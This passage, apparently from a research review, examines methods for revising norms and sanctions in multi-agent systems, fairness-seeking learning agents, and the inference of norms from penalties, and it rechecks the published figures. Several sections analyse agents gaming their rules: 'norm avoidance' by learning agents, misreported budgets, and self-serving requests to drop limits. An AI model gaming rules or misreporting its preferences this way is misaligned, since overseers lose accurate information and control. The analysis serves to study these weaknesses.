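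Even this small lead is doubtful, because NOVA's published rules break the model's limits. The model caps the catch rate at 50%, but the rate is 92% in the compromise, 100% in the second solution and 96% in the solution for five values. The redistribution shares should add up to 100%, but they total 276%, 269% and 372%.

Both violations would help NOVA. Detection contributes more to fairness than any other norm in Montes and Sierra's analysis, and their rules catch at most 45% of evaders. Paying out more than the fund contains would raise equality, because new money shrinks relative differences. If the two citizens with 40 and 60 each received another 100, the Gini index would fall from 0.1 to 0.033, although they would still be 20 apart.

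The printed numbers may be raw values that the program rescaled before using them. Halving the catch rates would bring them to between 46% and 50%, and dividing each share by the total would make the shares add up to 100%. Riad and colleagues do not mention rescaling, and it would not explain why group 4 has a gained amount of 1.05 in the solution for five values. With shares that add up to 100%, a group could reach that score only by paying no tax and receiving the entire fund with its 5% interest. The printed rules tax group 4 at 44% and allot it 77% of the fund, or 21% after rescaling.

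Montes and Sierra always use ten evaders, who can all fit into the poorest group of 40, whereas NOVA draws the number of evaders at random in each iteration. If there were ever 80 evaders, at most half could be in the poorest group, and fairness could not exceed 0. A sound comparison would run both methods on the same simulator with the same limits and number of evaders. The current results show that NOVA can find a compromise between two values, but not that it finds better rules than Montes and Sierra's method.

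### Moving the search to run time

The preprint assumes that the authority knows every group's values and that those values never change. If they changed, NOVA would have to repeat the search and the vote. With five values, a 500-generation search tests about 105,000 candidate tax codes. A government could not try these on real citizens, so it would need a simulator that predicts how people respond to a new tax, including how many start to evade it.

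Repeating the search would only retune the 12 numbers. If citizens began to hide their wealth abroad, none of the four norms would address it, and NOVA cannot add a fifth. Riad and colleagues planned to add this ability through norm emergence, along with an on-line method for aligning norms with several values. Golpayegani published another article on the subject, *Optimising multi-value alignment*, in October 2025. Its title again describes an evolutionary strategy and does not mention run-time use.

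In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that any match between norms and values is temporary, because members join and leave and their values change. They list detecting a mismatch and steering the system back as open research challenges. In NOVA's society, detecting a mismatch would at least require asking citizens what they value, which the vote does not do.

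## Revising norms and penalties while the system runs

NOVA cannot detect when its rules have stopped working, but mechanisms from two research groups can. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) have a central supervisor call for changes after comparing how often the system meets its objectives when agents obey a norm and when they break it. In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023) instead let the agents call for changes by reporting norms that get in their way.

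### Four ways to change a norm

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2017) describes a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs 40. The system could relax the norm (allow more behaviour) by raising the limit to 20 km/h or removing it halfway along the road. It could also keep the limit and cut the fine to €5 so that more drivers break it.

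Tightening a norm forbids more behaviour. If drivers keep to 50 km/h on a road but accelerate noisily as soon as they leave it, the system can extend the limit to the surrounding streets. Any other change replaces the norm. For example, on a narrow road where cars from one end have priority, the system could give priority to cars from the other end. The effect of a replacement is hard to predict because it may permit some behaviour the old norm prohibited and prohibit some the old norm permitted.

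### How the supervisor diagnoses a norm

The supervisor uses a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by arrows showing which affect the probabilities of others. Some variables describe the context, such as the weather and the time of day. Each norm has a variable with three values (obeyed, violated or disabled), and each objective has one with two (met or not met). Arrows run from the context to the norms and objectives, and from the norms to the objectives. The network can therefore store the probability that a city has few accidents on a stormy night when cars obey a particular norm.

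The supervisor learns these probabilities from records of the running system. Once new records hardly change them, it checks whether the probability of meeting the objectives has reached the designer's target. If not, it finds the context in which failure is most likely and asks up to three questions about each norm in force there:

1. Does the system do better with the norm disabled? If so, the supervisor disables or relaxes it.
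2. If not, does the system do better when agents break the norm? If so, the supervisor relaxes it, so that the useful behaviour becomes legal.
3. If the system does better when agents obey, were they more likely to be breaking the norm or obeying it when the objectives failed? If they were breaking it, the supervisor tightens or replaces it. If they were obeying it, the supervisor leaves it alone or tightens it.

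The table gives invented figures for three norms in one context. The target is 0.80, and the system would do worse without any of them.

| Norm | Violation rate | Success if obeyed | Success if broken | Success overall | Share of failures in which agents broke the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 83% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 12% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 9% |

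For norm A, the overall probability of success is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70. Of the 0.30 probability of failure, violations account for 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, or 83%. Norm A works when agents obey it, but they break it too often. Agents usually obey norm B, and even perfect obedience would raise success only to 0.60, so the norm itself is too weak. Obeying norm C makes success less likely.

Tightening is an odd way to fix norm A, since drivers who ignore a 50 km/h limit are unlikely to respect a 40 km/h limit. Raising the penalty would make more sense, but this first version of the supervisor had no penalties to adjust. Dell'Anna and colleagues assumed regimentation, although their simulated cars followed the prescribed routes only 80% of the time.

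The comparison can also confuse cause and effect. A traffic jam forces every car to stay below the speed limit, so the records may link obedience with failure even if the limit does not cause jams. Including traffic density in the context reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the same number of cars can produce a jam at one moment and not at another. As with IRON's necessity score, the supervisor can make the comparison only after some agents have broken the norm.

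### Setting a fine from what agents would pay

In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) keep the norm and change only the fine. The supervisor has an estimate of what each type of agent prefers to do and of its budget, which is the most it would pay to do it. An agent has a reason to break a norm if it prefers the forbidden behaviour and its budget covers the fine.

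Their simulation has four types of driver. Three prefer to drive fast and would pay fines of up to 0, 1 and 2 units respectively to do so. The fourth type, cautious drivers, prefer to drive slowly. If each type makes up a quarter of the population, at most 75% of drivers break the speed limit when the fine is 0, 50% when it is 1, 25% when it is 2 and none when it is 3. The actual rate may be lower, because a driver stuck behind other cars cannot speed.

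With these drivers, the supervisor can calculate a fine for norm A. If *v* is the violation rate, the target requires:

0.90 × (1 − *v*) + 0.50 × *v* = 0.80, so *v* = 0.25

A fine of 2 should therefore be enough. Dell'Anna and colleagues call this strategy "sensitivity". A simpler strategy, "synergy", determines only whether violations should rise or fall, then moves to the nearest untried fine that should have that effect. Changing the fine would not make norm C reach the target, because every driver would have to break it and the cautious quarter would obey even without a fine.

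Setting the fine at the largest budget plus 1 would make every driver comply, but full compliance is not always best for the system. In one scenario with mostly cautious drivers and a limit of 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), when traffic was light and an obstacle blocked one lane, the supervisor reached its target only if the violation rate was between 9% and 17%. With a fine of 2, only the drivers with the largest budgets still speed, so they can in effect pay for permission. The supervisor does not account for this unfairness because its objectives cover only trip times and stationary cars.

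In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) extend the method to several norms at once, such as a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. Raising the fine for one norm could lead agents to break another. Dell'Anna et al. prove that if agents' preferences are consistent, a higher fine cannot raise the predicted maximum violation rate of any norm. Consistency means, for example, that a driver who prefers 100 km/h to 80 km/h when following closely also prefers it when keeping a long distance.

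The extension greatly enlarges the search. With four possible fines and four contexts, one norm allows 4⁴ = 256 combinations and two allow 65,536. The extension also assumes that the estimated preferences are accurate and the same in every context. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that agents could declare their preferences on entry or that the system could learn them from behaviour. Either way, the estimates would become inaccurate for a driver whose preferences change because their child has a medical emergency.

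If a norm is as weak as B, changing the fine cannot repair it. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) returns to revising the content of norms, using recorded behaviour.

### The traffic experiments

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the first supervisor in a simulation of the German city of Eichstätt, with 600 cars by day and 300 at night. The norms could require self-driving cars, a tenth of the total, to follow an adaptive or a fixed navigation service, and junctions to use adaptive lights, fixed lights or priority signs. With 12 possible sets of norms for each of four contexts, there were 20,736 configurations, and the experiment used 84 of them.

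The two objectives were an average trip of less than 2.5 times the ideal duration and fewer than four accidents a day. These thresholds replace the weights of a utility function, but they still fix a trade-off. A day with three accidents and trips averaging 2.4 times the ideal duration is a success, while a day with no accidents and trips averaging 2.6 times is a failure. The thresholds also don't measure how far a day misses an objective, so four accidents count the same as 40.

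The supervisor started from each of the 84 configurations in turn and revised the norms until it reached the target probability. One version proposed a revision for every active norm. The state-based version first checked the average level of obedience and success, then proposed one type of revision at a time. The three baselines searched nearby configurations without using information about which norms worked.

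| Target probability | Acceptable configurations | Steps, baselines | Steps, every norm revised | Steps, state-based | Random order (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 69 to 89 | 64.9 | 79.7 | 27.3 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 19 to 24 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| 0.37 | 15 | 11 to 18 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

The last column is calculated, not taken from the experiment. If *k* of *n* configurations are acceptable, trying them in random order takes (*n* + 1) / (*k* + 1) − 1 steps on average. The published counts include returns to configurations the search had already tried, which may inflate them somewhat by comparison.

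The state-based version did very well at the lowest target, averaging 0.82 steps. Fifteen of the 84 starting points were already acceptable, so this is the average that would result if each of the other 69 needed exactly one revision. But at the highest target, all the methods needed more than twice as many steps as a random order would. They tried nearby configurations first, and the two acceptable ones were further from the rest. Dell'Anna and colleagues conclude that their algorithms should explore more widely when they do not find a good configuration quickly.

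Even the two best configurations met the objectives with an average probability of only 0.54. Slow searches would also be a problem in a real city, since the supervisor checks the objectives once a day. If the probabilities took 30 days to settle after each change, 65 steps would take more than five years.

The 2019 experiment used a circular road with two lanes, 40 or 100 cars, and sometimes a stationary car as an obstacle. The objectives were to keep trips short and have fewer than 10% of cars at a standstill. Across six scenarios, the sensitivity strategy needed an average of 4.98 steps to find acceptable fines and the synergy strategy 14.73, compared with 31 to 209 for the baselines. The table shows the five scenarios for which the number of acceptable combinations was stated, and includes the best baseline overall, which searched the ten nearest combinations.

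| Drivers and speed limit | Acceptable combinations out of 256 | Ten nearest | Synergy | Sensitivity | Random order (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix, 3 m/s | 73 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Even mix, 8 m/s | 17 | 49.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Mostly cautious, 3 m/s | 10 | 28.9 | 50.0 | 14.1 | 22.4 |
| Mostly cautious, 8 m/s | 49 | 59.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Mostly fast with large budgets, 8 m/s | 65 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

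The baseline is worse than a random order in all five scenarios, so the published comparison makes the supervisor look better than it is. Sensitivity still beats a random order in four scenarios, but synergy does so in only two. Knowing how much the violation rate should change is therefore much more useful than knowing only whether it should rise or fall. However, the supervisor knew the simulated drivers' exact budgets, and the experiment does not show how well it would work with rough estimates.

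### Letting agents ask for a change

In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) argue that an agent may notice a bad norm long before an outside observer does. Obeying the norm may lead to a conflict, or the agent may repeatedly find that breaking it is the rational choice. The agent may also have an idea for a better norm. Their framework draws on Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, including the principle that people affected by rules should take part in making them.

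The agent sends its request to a synthesiser, a program that looks after one group of agents and observes only them. In it, the agent states what it tried to do, what happened, what it expected and why. If the request does not warrant action, the synthesiser rejects it. Otherwise, the synthesiser looks for a change to the rules that would produce the expected result, and the other synthesisers vote on the proposal. If a majority approves, a final authority called the Oracle accepts or rejects it.

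In the position paper, the Oracle can access the state of the whole system, and a human may have to approve changes where a mistake could be catastrophic. Morris-Martin and colleagues warn that repeated changes could destabilise the system. The Oracle in the 2023 implementation only consults a list of changes it must reject.

The 2023 implementation finds a change by using inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. The synthesiser takes up to seven consecutive states of the system, centred on the action that caused the complaint, and extracts facts that should be true and facts that should not. The program then adds or deletes rules, or conditions within rules, until the result fits all the examples.

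Morris-Martin and colleagues tested this in a simulated building where eight agents tried to visit two rooms. Each of the two synthesisers had only a partial view. The researchers planted four faults in the rules and ran eight simulations for each.

| Planted fault | Correct repair | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room commits a violation by arriving early | Delete the rule | 6 of 8 |
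| The rules do not record that an agent has entered a room | Add the missing rule | 5 of 8 |
| The limit on a room's capacity applies even during a meeting | Add an exception for meetings | 8 of 8 |
| The rule against arriving early is in force, and another rule has an impossible condition | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 of 8 |

The method succeeded in 27 of 32 runs. In the five failures, the synthesiser had too few examples because it could not observe all the relevant agents. Three of those runs had to be stopped by hand because the search did not finish. Giving synthesisers information about every agent would avoid this problem, but it made the search considerably slower.

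These results show that agents' complaints can lead to correct repairs, but the test was easy in several ways. Each fault had a known repair, and the researchers marked by hand which rules the program could change. The agents always obeyed the rules and reported every problem honestly. The test had no baseline, and the researchers measured whether agents could complete their visits, not whether the building as a whole worked better.

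The capacity limit also exposed a weakness in the vote. In some runs, the synthesiser proposed deleting the limit, and the Oracle rejected the proposal. Proposals reach the Oracle only after a successful vote, so the other synthesiser must have approved the deletion. With only two synthesisers, its single vote was a majority. It had checked only whether its own agents could complete the affected action, and removing a restriction rarely prevents that.

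### Information, autonomy and self-serving requests

The central supervisor needs much more data than a synthesiser. It must monitor every norm and objective without error, collect enough records in each context, and know the agents' budgets if it is to set fines. However, it can discover a harmful norm that no agent has complained about. A synthesiser can start from one complaint and seven states, although it needs a complete formal description of the rules. It would miss harm to anyone who cannot send a request, such as people who live beside a noisy road.

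With fines, agents can break a norm and pay, but they have no say in what it requires. A driver with an unusual need has almost no effect on the supervisor's averages. A request lets that driver start a change directly, though synthesisers and the Oracle still decide the outcome.

Agents can distort the supervisor's evidence, although they cannot send it self-serving requests. Drivers who broke a speed limit only on clear roads would make speeding look harmless, and the supervisor might then relax the limit. A driver willing to pay 2 could also claim a budget of 0. The supervisor might set the fine at 1, expecting the driver to obey, but the driver would pay it and speed. This lie would probably not work for long, because the supervisor would see more violations than it predicted and could raise the fine.

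Agent-directed synthesis is more open to manipulation, because each request is an attempt to change the rules in the sender's favour. Alcaraz describes "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games its norms, and letting such an agent request changes would give it another way to do so. If a driver asked to abolish a speed limit, a synthesiser might approve because its own drivers could still complete their trips. The Oracle would block the change only if that change was on its list, so someone would have to foresee harmful changes before the system runs.

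The Oracle could rely less on that list if it used the supervisor's records. Before approving a request to drop a norm, it could check how often the system met its objectives when agents broke that norm. This check would work only for norms that agents sometimes break, and the agents in the room simulations never broke any.

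## Agents that weigh their own gain against fairness

In the methods so far, a program outside the agents wrote or adjusted the rules, even when the agents asked for the change. Norm emergence relies instead on the agents' own learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring the most reward over time. Nobody has to tell it which behaviour is right, but an agent rewarded only for its own gain will consider other agents only as far as they affect that gain.

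When agents pursue only their own gain, the norms that emerge can leave some of them badly off. One remedy is to give each agent fairness as a second objective and let it learn to balance the two.

### Raising the minimum

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, take their idea of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls. His maximin principle favours the option that is best for whoever is worst off. Suppose three agents could end up with a welfare of 9, 8 and 1 or with 6, 5 and 4. The first option has the larger sum, 18 against 15, but maximin favours the second because its minimum is 4 rather than 1. The principle can greatly reduce total welfare, since it also prefers 4, 4 and 4, which sum to 12, to 9, 8 and 3, which sum to 20.

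Woodgate and colleagues chose a philosophical principle because they distrust norms copied from existing behaviour. If a society already exploits some of its members, an agent that learns from what others do will learn to exploit them too.

Woodgate and colleagues' RAWL·E agents gather berries, eat them and can throw them to each other. Each agent observes the well-being of every other agent, meaning how many more steps that agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. After acting, an agent checks whether the lowest well-being in the group has changed. It gives itself a bonus of 0.4 if the minimum rose and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else. Woodgate and colleagues call this bonus or penalty a self-directed sanction and compare it to happiness at having helped or guilt at having failed to. The agent adds the sanction to its ordinary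 reward and learns from the total.

The paper's formal definition differs slightly in that it applies the penalty whenever the minimum falls. All agents lose health at every step, so under this definition an agent would incur the penalty on most steps, even when it could not have helped.

The baseline agents learn in the same way but have no self-directed sanction. They also earn 0.5 for throwing a berry, so they are not purely selfish. Woodgate and colleagues cut the RAWL·E agents' reward for eating or finding a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 so that extra rewards would not give them an advantage. The table shows what an agent earns immediately when it has a berry that the worst-off agent needs.

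| Action | Baseline agent | RAWL·E agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Throw it to the worst-off agent | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The baseline agent gets 0.5 more for eating the berry than for throwing it, while the RAWL·E agent gets 0.5 more for throwing it. The sanction accounts for 0.8 of this 1.0 shift, and the lower reward for eating accounts for the other 0.2. The lower reward was meant to make the comparison fair, but it also makes throwing more attractive. The figure of 0.4 works like a weight in a weighted sum, but it is the same whether the worst-off agent gains a little or a lot.

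### From habits to a list of norms

Each agent keeps a record of its own behaviour as rules with a condition and an action. One such rule is to throw a berry if the agent's health is high, it has a medium number of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low. A rule's fitness is the number of times the agent has used it, multiplied by the reward it brought and by a factor that shrinks as the rule ages. Agents regularly discard the least fit rules when the record is too long. A rule counts as a norm once 90% of the agents share it, which in a group of four means all of them.

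Woodgate and colleagues tested the agents in two settings. In the "capabilities" harvest, short agents can collect berries only from the ground and tall agents only from trees. In the "allotment" harvest, each agent may pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots yield more than others. Each test ran for 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps.

Norms about throwing berries emerged in both societies, but RAWL·E agents used them more. The average number of uses was 26.6 against 14.6 in the capabilities harvest and 41.9 against 26.3 in the allotment harvest. RAWL·E agents' norms were also more general, such as one that agents in high health should throw berries.

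| Average result | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
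| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Inequality fell by about 40% to 50%, and the well-being of the worst-off agent rose by 32% in one setting and 51% in the other. Total well-being did not fall, and it was significantly higher in the allotment harvest. Societies of RAWL·E agents also survived slightly longer, but Woodgate and colleagues classify the effect size as negligible.

The differences in berries eaten, both by the worst-off agent and in total, are not statistically significant. A berry in an agent's bag adds as much to its well-being as one it has eaten, so the worst-off agents probably benefited mainly from having more food in reserve.

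The printed settings don't fully match these results. An agent that starts with a health of 5.0 and loses 0.01 per step could live for 500 steps without eating. Yet episodes ended before the 50-step limit on average, which happens only if all the agents die.

### Does maximin help the worst-off?

The baseline agents, unlike RAWL·E agents, have no fairness objective, so the experiment cannot show whether maximin works better than another principle. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compares several principles in a similar harvest where each agent can collect berries of only one colour. Utilitarian agents reward themselves for raising the total, and egalitarian agents reward themselves for reducing the differences from the average. A fifth type, PriENE, pursues its own gain but averages the sanctions from the three other principles.

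| Agents | Gini index | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

Maximin agents barely raised the minimum above the egoists' level, but they achieved the largest total. Egalitarian agents did the most for the worst-off. These are preliminary averages with no measure of spread, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, they show that rewarding agents for following a principle does not guarantee the intended outcome. An agent receives its bonus for any immediate rise in the minimum, however small, while the minimum that matters is the one at the end of the episode. Designers therefore have to measure the outcome rather than infer it from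 the objective.

### Two objectives in a bargaining game

The harvest is too complicated for us to trace exactly how the two objectives interact, but the ultimatum game is simpler. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. In experiments, people usually offer 40% to 50% of the money and often refuse offers below 20%. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

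*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) simulates two players who learn this game over at least 100 million rounds. The proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder chooses one of these shares as the lowest it will accept.

Each player keeps two tables. One estimates how much money each action will eventually bring, given what both players did in the previous round. The other estimates how much fairness reward it will bring. Both players earn a fairness reward *r* whenever their payoffs are equal. After each round, a player updates both tables:

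new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate for the next round)

To choose an action, the player combines the tables:

combined estimate = (1 − ω) × money estimate + ω × fairness estimate

The coefficient ω, the fairness pressure, lies between 0 and 1. The player picks the action with the highest combined estimate, except in 1% of rounds, when it acts at random.

Even without the second objective (ω = 0), about 85% of offers are equal splits. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already explained in *Decoding fairness* why players who learn only from money behave like this. A responder who rejects offers below half loses money in the short run but may teach the proposer that low offers fail. Once both settle on an equal split, neither has a reason to leave it. This works only if players retain past experience and value future rewards; otherwise, they mostly settle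 on low offers. Nearly all players end up with equal splits when the low offer is 0.1, but only about half do when it is 0.45.

Adding the fairness objective raises the share of equal offers from 85% to almost 100%. With *r* at 0.2, responders mostly insist on half under weak pressure (ω = 0.2). Under moderate pressure (ω = 0.5), most become willing to accept 0.3, although proposers now nearly always offer half. Under strong pressure (ω = 0.8), most again insist on half.

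Zhang and colleagues trace this reversal to competition between the two preferences. At moderate pressure, the responder's combined estimates favour the lower threshold in the two most common situations. Zhang and colleagues call such responders forgiving because they accept the low offers that a fair proposer occasionally makes by accident.

The immediate rewards from refusing a low offer suggest a more specific explanation. If the responder accepts 0.3, it gets the money but no fairness reward. If it refuses, both players get nothing, which counts as fair in the model because their payoffs are equal.

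| Fairness pressure ω | Accept 0.3: (1 − ω) × 0.3 | Refuse: ω × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Accepting brings more than refusing until ω reaches 0.6, which fits the change between moderate and strong pressure. At weak pressure, responders refuse low offers despite the immediate loss because the proposer learns from refusals to offer more. At moderate pressure, the proposer's fairness objective already leads it to offer half, so the responder no longer gains by refusing low offers and can accept an occasional offer of 0.3.

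The return to strictness therefore probably depends on how the model defines fairness. If a refused offer earned no fairness reward, a responder would gain nothing from refusing an accidental low offer, however strong the pressure. The model instead treats a refusal as perfectly fair, because both players leave with nothing. As ω approaches 1 and money stops counting, this definition leads responders to choose all three thresholds, including 0.8, about equally often, so about a third of the equal offers fail.

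In another version, only the responder values fairness. The proposer learns from money alone and sees only its own previous offer. When the responder's fairness pressure and reward are low, both players settle on 0.3. As these rise, the players move to equal splits, so it can be enough for one player to value fairness. At an ω of 0, however, this version produces none of the fairness that money alone produced in the original, so what the proposer can observe may matter as much as its objective.

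### Learning the weights from choices

Both experiments depend on numbers that researchers set by hand: the sanction of 0.4 in the harvest, and ω and *r* in the game. An agent's choices can reveal such numbers. If *r* is 0.2 and a responder who considers only the current round accepts an offer of 0.3, its ω must be below 0.6, and observing more of its choices would narrow the range.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to whole societies. In their method, each agent compares pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. It states which trajectory better serves each value, such as safety or comfort, and which it prefers overall. They assume agents roughly agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it.

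Suppose trajectory A scores 2 for safety and 1 for speed, while B scores 1 and 3. With weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on speed, A totals 1.8 and B totals 1.4. The method converts the totals into a probability of choosing A:

exp(1.8) / (exp(1.8) + exp(1.4)) = 0.60

With the weights reversed, the totals are 1.2 and 2.6, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.20. An agent's choice of A is therefore evidence that it cares more about safety. The method puts each agent into the group whose weights best predict its choices, adjusts the scores and weights to fit those choices, and repeats both steps. Meanwhile, it learns a course of action for each group and asks agents about the resulting trajectories.

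Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In one test, 15 agents judged how firefighters should balance professional procedure against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 agents judged a car that had to balance reaching its destination, protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps. The comparison included their earlier method, which makes no queries during learning, and PbMORL, an existing method that learns objectives from preferences but does not identify groups. The last two columns compare the hypervolume of the learned behaviour with the hypervolume achieved by an algorithm given the true objectives.

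| Method | Preferences predicted, firefighters | Preferences predicted, car | Relative hypervolume, firefighters | Relative hypervolume, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 91.5% | 77.1% | 0% | 39% |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.0% | 77% | 97% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% | 96% | 95% |

For the firefighters, the earlier method predicted over 90% of preferences but learned worthless behaviour, because scores that fit a fixed set of examples can fail in situations the examples do not cover. Questions about the learner's own behaviour help to correct this. The new method is clearly better than PbMORL for the firefighters but only about equal to it for the car. It found four or five groups of firefighter agents, where there were five distinct sets of weights, and four to six groups in the car test, where there were 14 sets.

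The number of questions is a serious obstacle. The published settings for the firefighters imply 400 rounds in which 11 agents each compare 300 pairs, for a total of 1.32 million comparisons, and each comparison requires three answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would have to ask fewer questions.

Their earlier method has at least worked with real people's choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied it to data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The method divided them into about 262 who cared mostly about comfort, 88 who cared mostly about time and 38 who cared mostly about cost. These groups accounted for 84.5% of the choices, compared with 80.7% for a single set of weights. Business travellers were more than twice as common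 in the time group as in the whole sample, although the method had no information about why people were travelling.

The label "comfort" is less reliable. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where these criteria disagreed, the model learned which route to count as more comfortable. With a single group, the model put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that this flexibility in the definition was the reason. The learned measure of comfort may therefore include other factors that helped to predict the choices.

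Learned weights also bring back the problem that led Woodgate and colleagues to maximin. If most people care little about the worst-off, weights learned from their preferences will reflect that. A designer who already has norms ranked by priority can set the weights without relying on preferences or trial and error. Neufeld et al. (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as an objective and use an algorithm to choose weights that respect the priorities.

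### When a habit is a norm

The 90% test for norms among RAWL·E agents is easy to pass. Under one rule that emerged, agents with no berries move. They all follow it because they have nothing to eat or throw, not because anyone expects it of them. By this test, any action that suits everyone in the same situation would count as a norm.

Philosophers usually require more than regular behaviour before they call something a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate or forbidden, which typically appear as regularities maintained by social sanctions and pressure. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people's preference for following a norm depends on how they expect others to behave and what they think others expect of them.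 *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) also distinguishes following a norm from endorsing it.

Throwing berries meets few of these conditions. A RAWL·E agent rewards or punishes only itself, and its bonus for helping does not depend on whether others help. The list of norms summarises the agent's behaviour but does not influence it, since the agent chooses actions from its observations and learned estimates. One could test this directly by replacing one agent with another that never throws berries. If the other agents carried on as before, they would share a habit of helping but not a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

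Behavior in the ultimatum game comes closer to a norm when players care only about money. Responders refuse offers that are too low, which loses both players money, and proposers learn to offer half. Refusing works as a sanction, even though responders do it for their own gain. At moderate fairness pressure, offers are more equal, but most responders no longer enforce them. A new proposer who cared only about money could then offer 0.3, and most responders would accept it, at least at first.

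## Learning rules from the penalties other agents impose

When a responder in the ultimatum game refuses a low offer, only the proposer learns from it, but in a larger group a sanction can also teach the agents watching. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a key function of sanctions is to signal what the group approves of to everyone who sees or hears about them, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning acts directly only on the agent that receives it.

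An agent that joins such a group has no list of the group's norms. It can observe only what the other agents do and whom they penalise. To infer the norms, it could train a neural network on past penalties or calculate how probable each possible norm is.

### A classifier trained on penalties

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) give each agent a classifier, a neural network that estimates from an image of a situation how likely the group is to disapprove. Agents show disapproval by zapping each other with a short-range beam. They share a public record of all sanctions but keep their rewards and strategies private. On real roads, such a record could store when drivers honk at each other, and a self-driving car could use it to learn the driving customs of a new city.

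Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a game. Whenever one agent has the chance to zap another, the public record stores what it saw just beforehand and whether it zapped. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding back counts as approval.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on the record.
3. An agent that zaps another gets a bonus, α, if its classifier put the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more. Otherwise it pays a penalty, β. An agent that does not zap gets neither.
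4. The agent adds the bonus or penalty to its reward from the game and updates its strategy by reinforcement learning.

Agents therefore learn to punish what the group punishes, and to avoid behaviour that leads others to zap them.

This loop can turn a weak pattern into a norm. Training gives zaps and cases without a zap equal total weight, however rare zaps are, so the classifier predicts disapproval wherever agents zap more often than average. Suppose half of all chances to zap involve a grey agent, and agents take 3% of those chances but only 1% of the others. Grey agents then account for 75% of the zaps and 49% of the cases without one. An ideal classifier would predict disapproval for a grey agent with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.49) = 0.60. From then on, zapping a grey agent earns a bonus, even though agents have so far passed up 97% of their chances to zap one.

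### Agreeing on a colour

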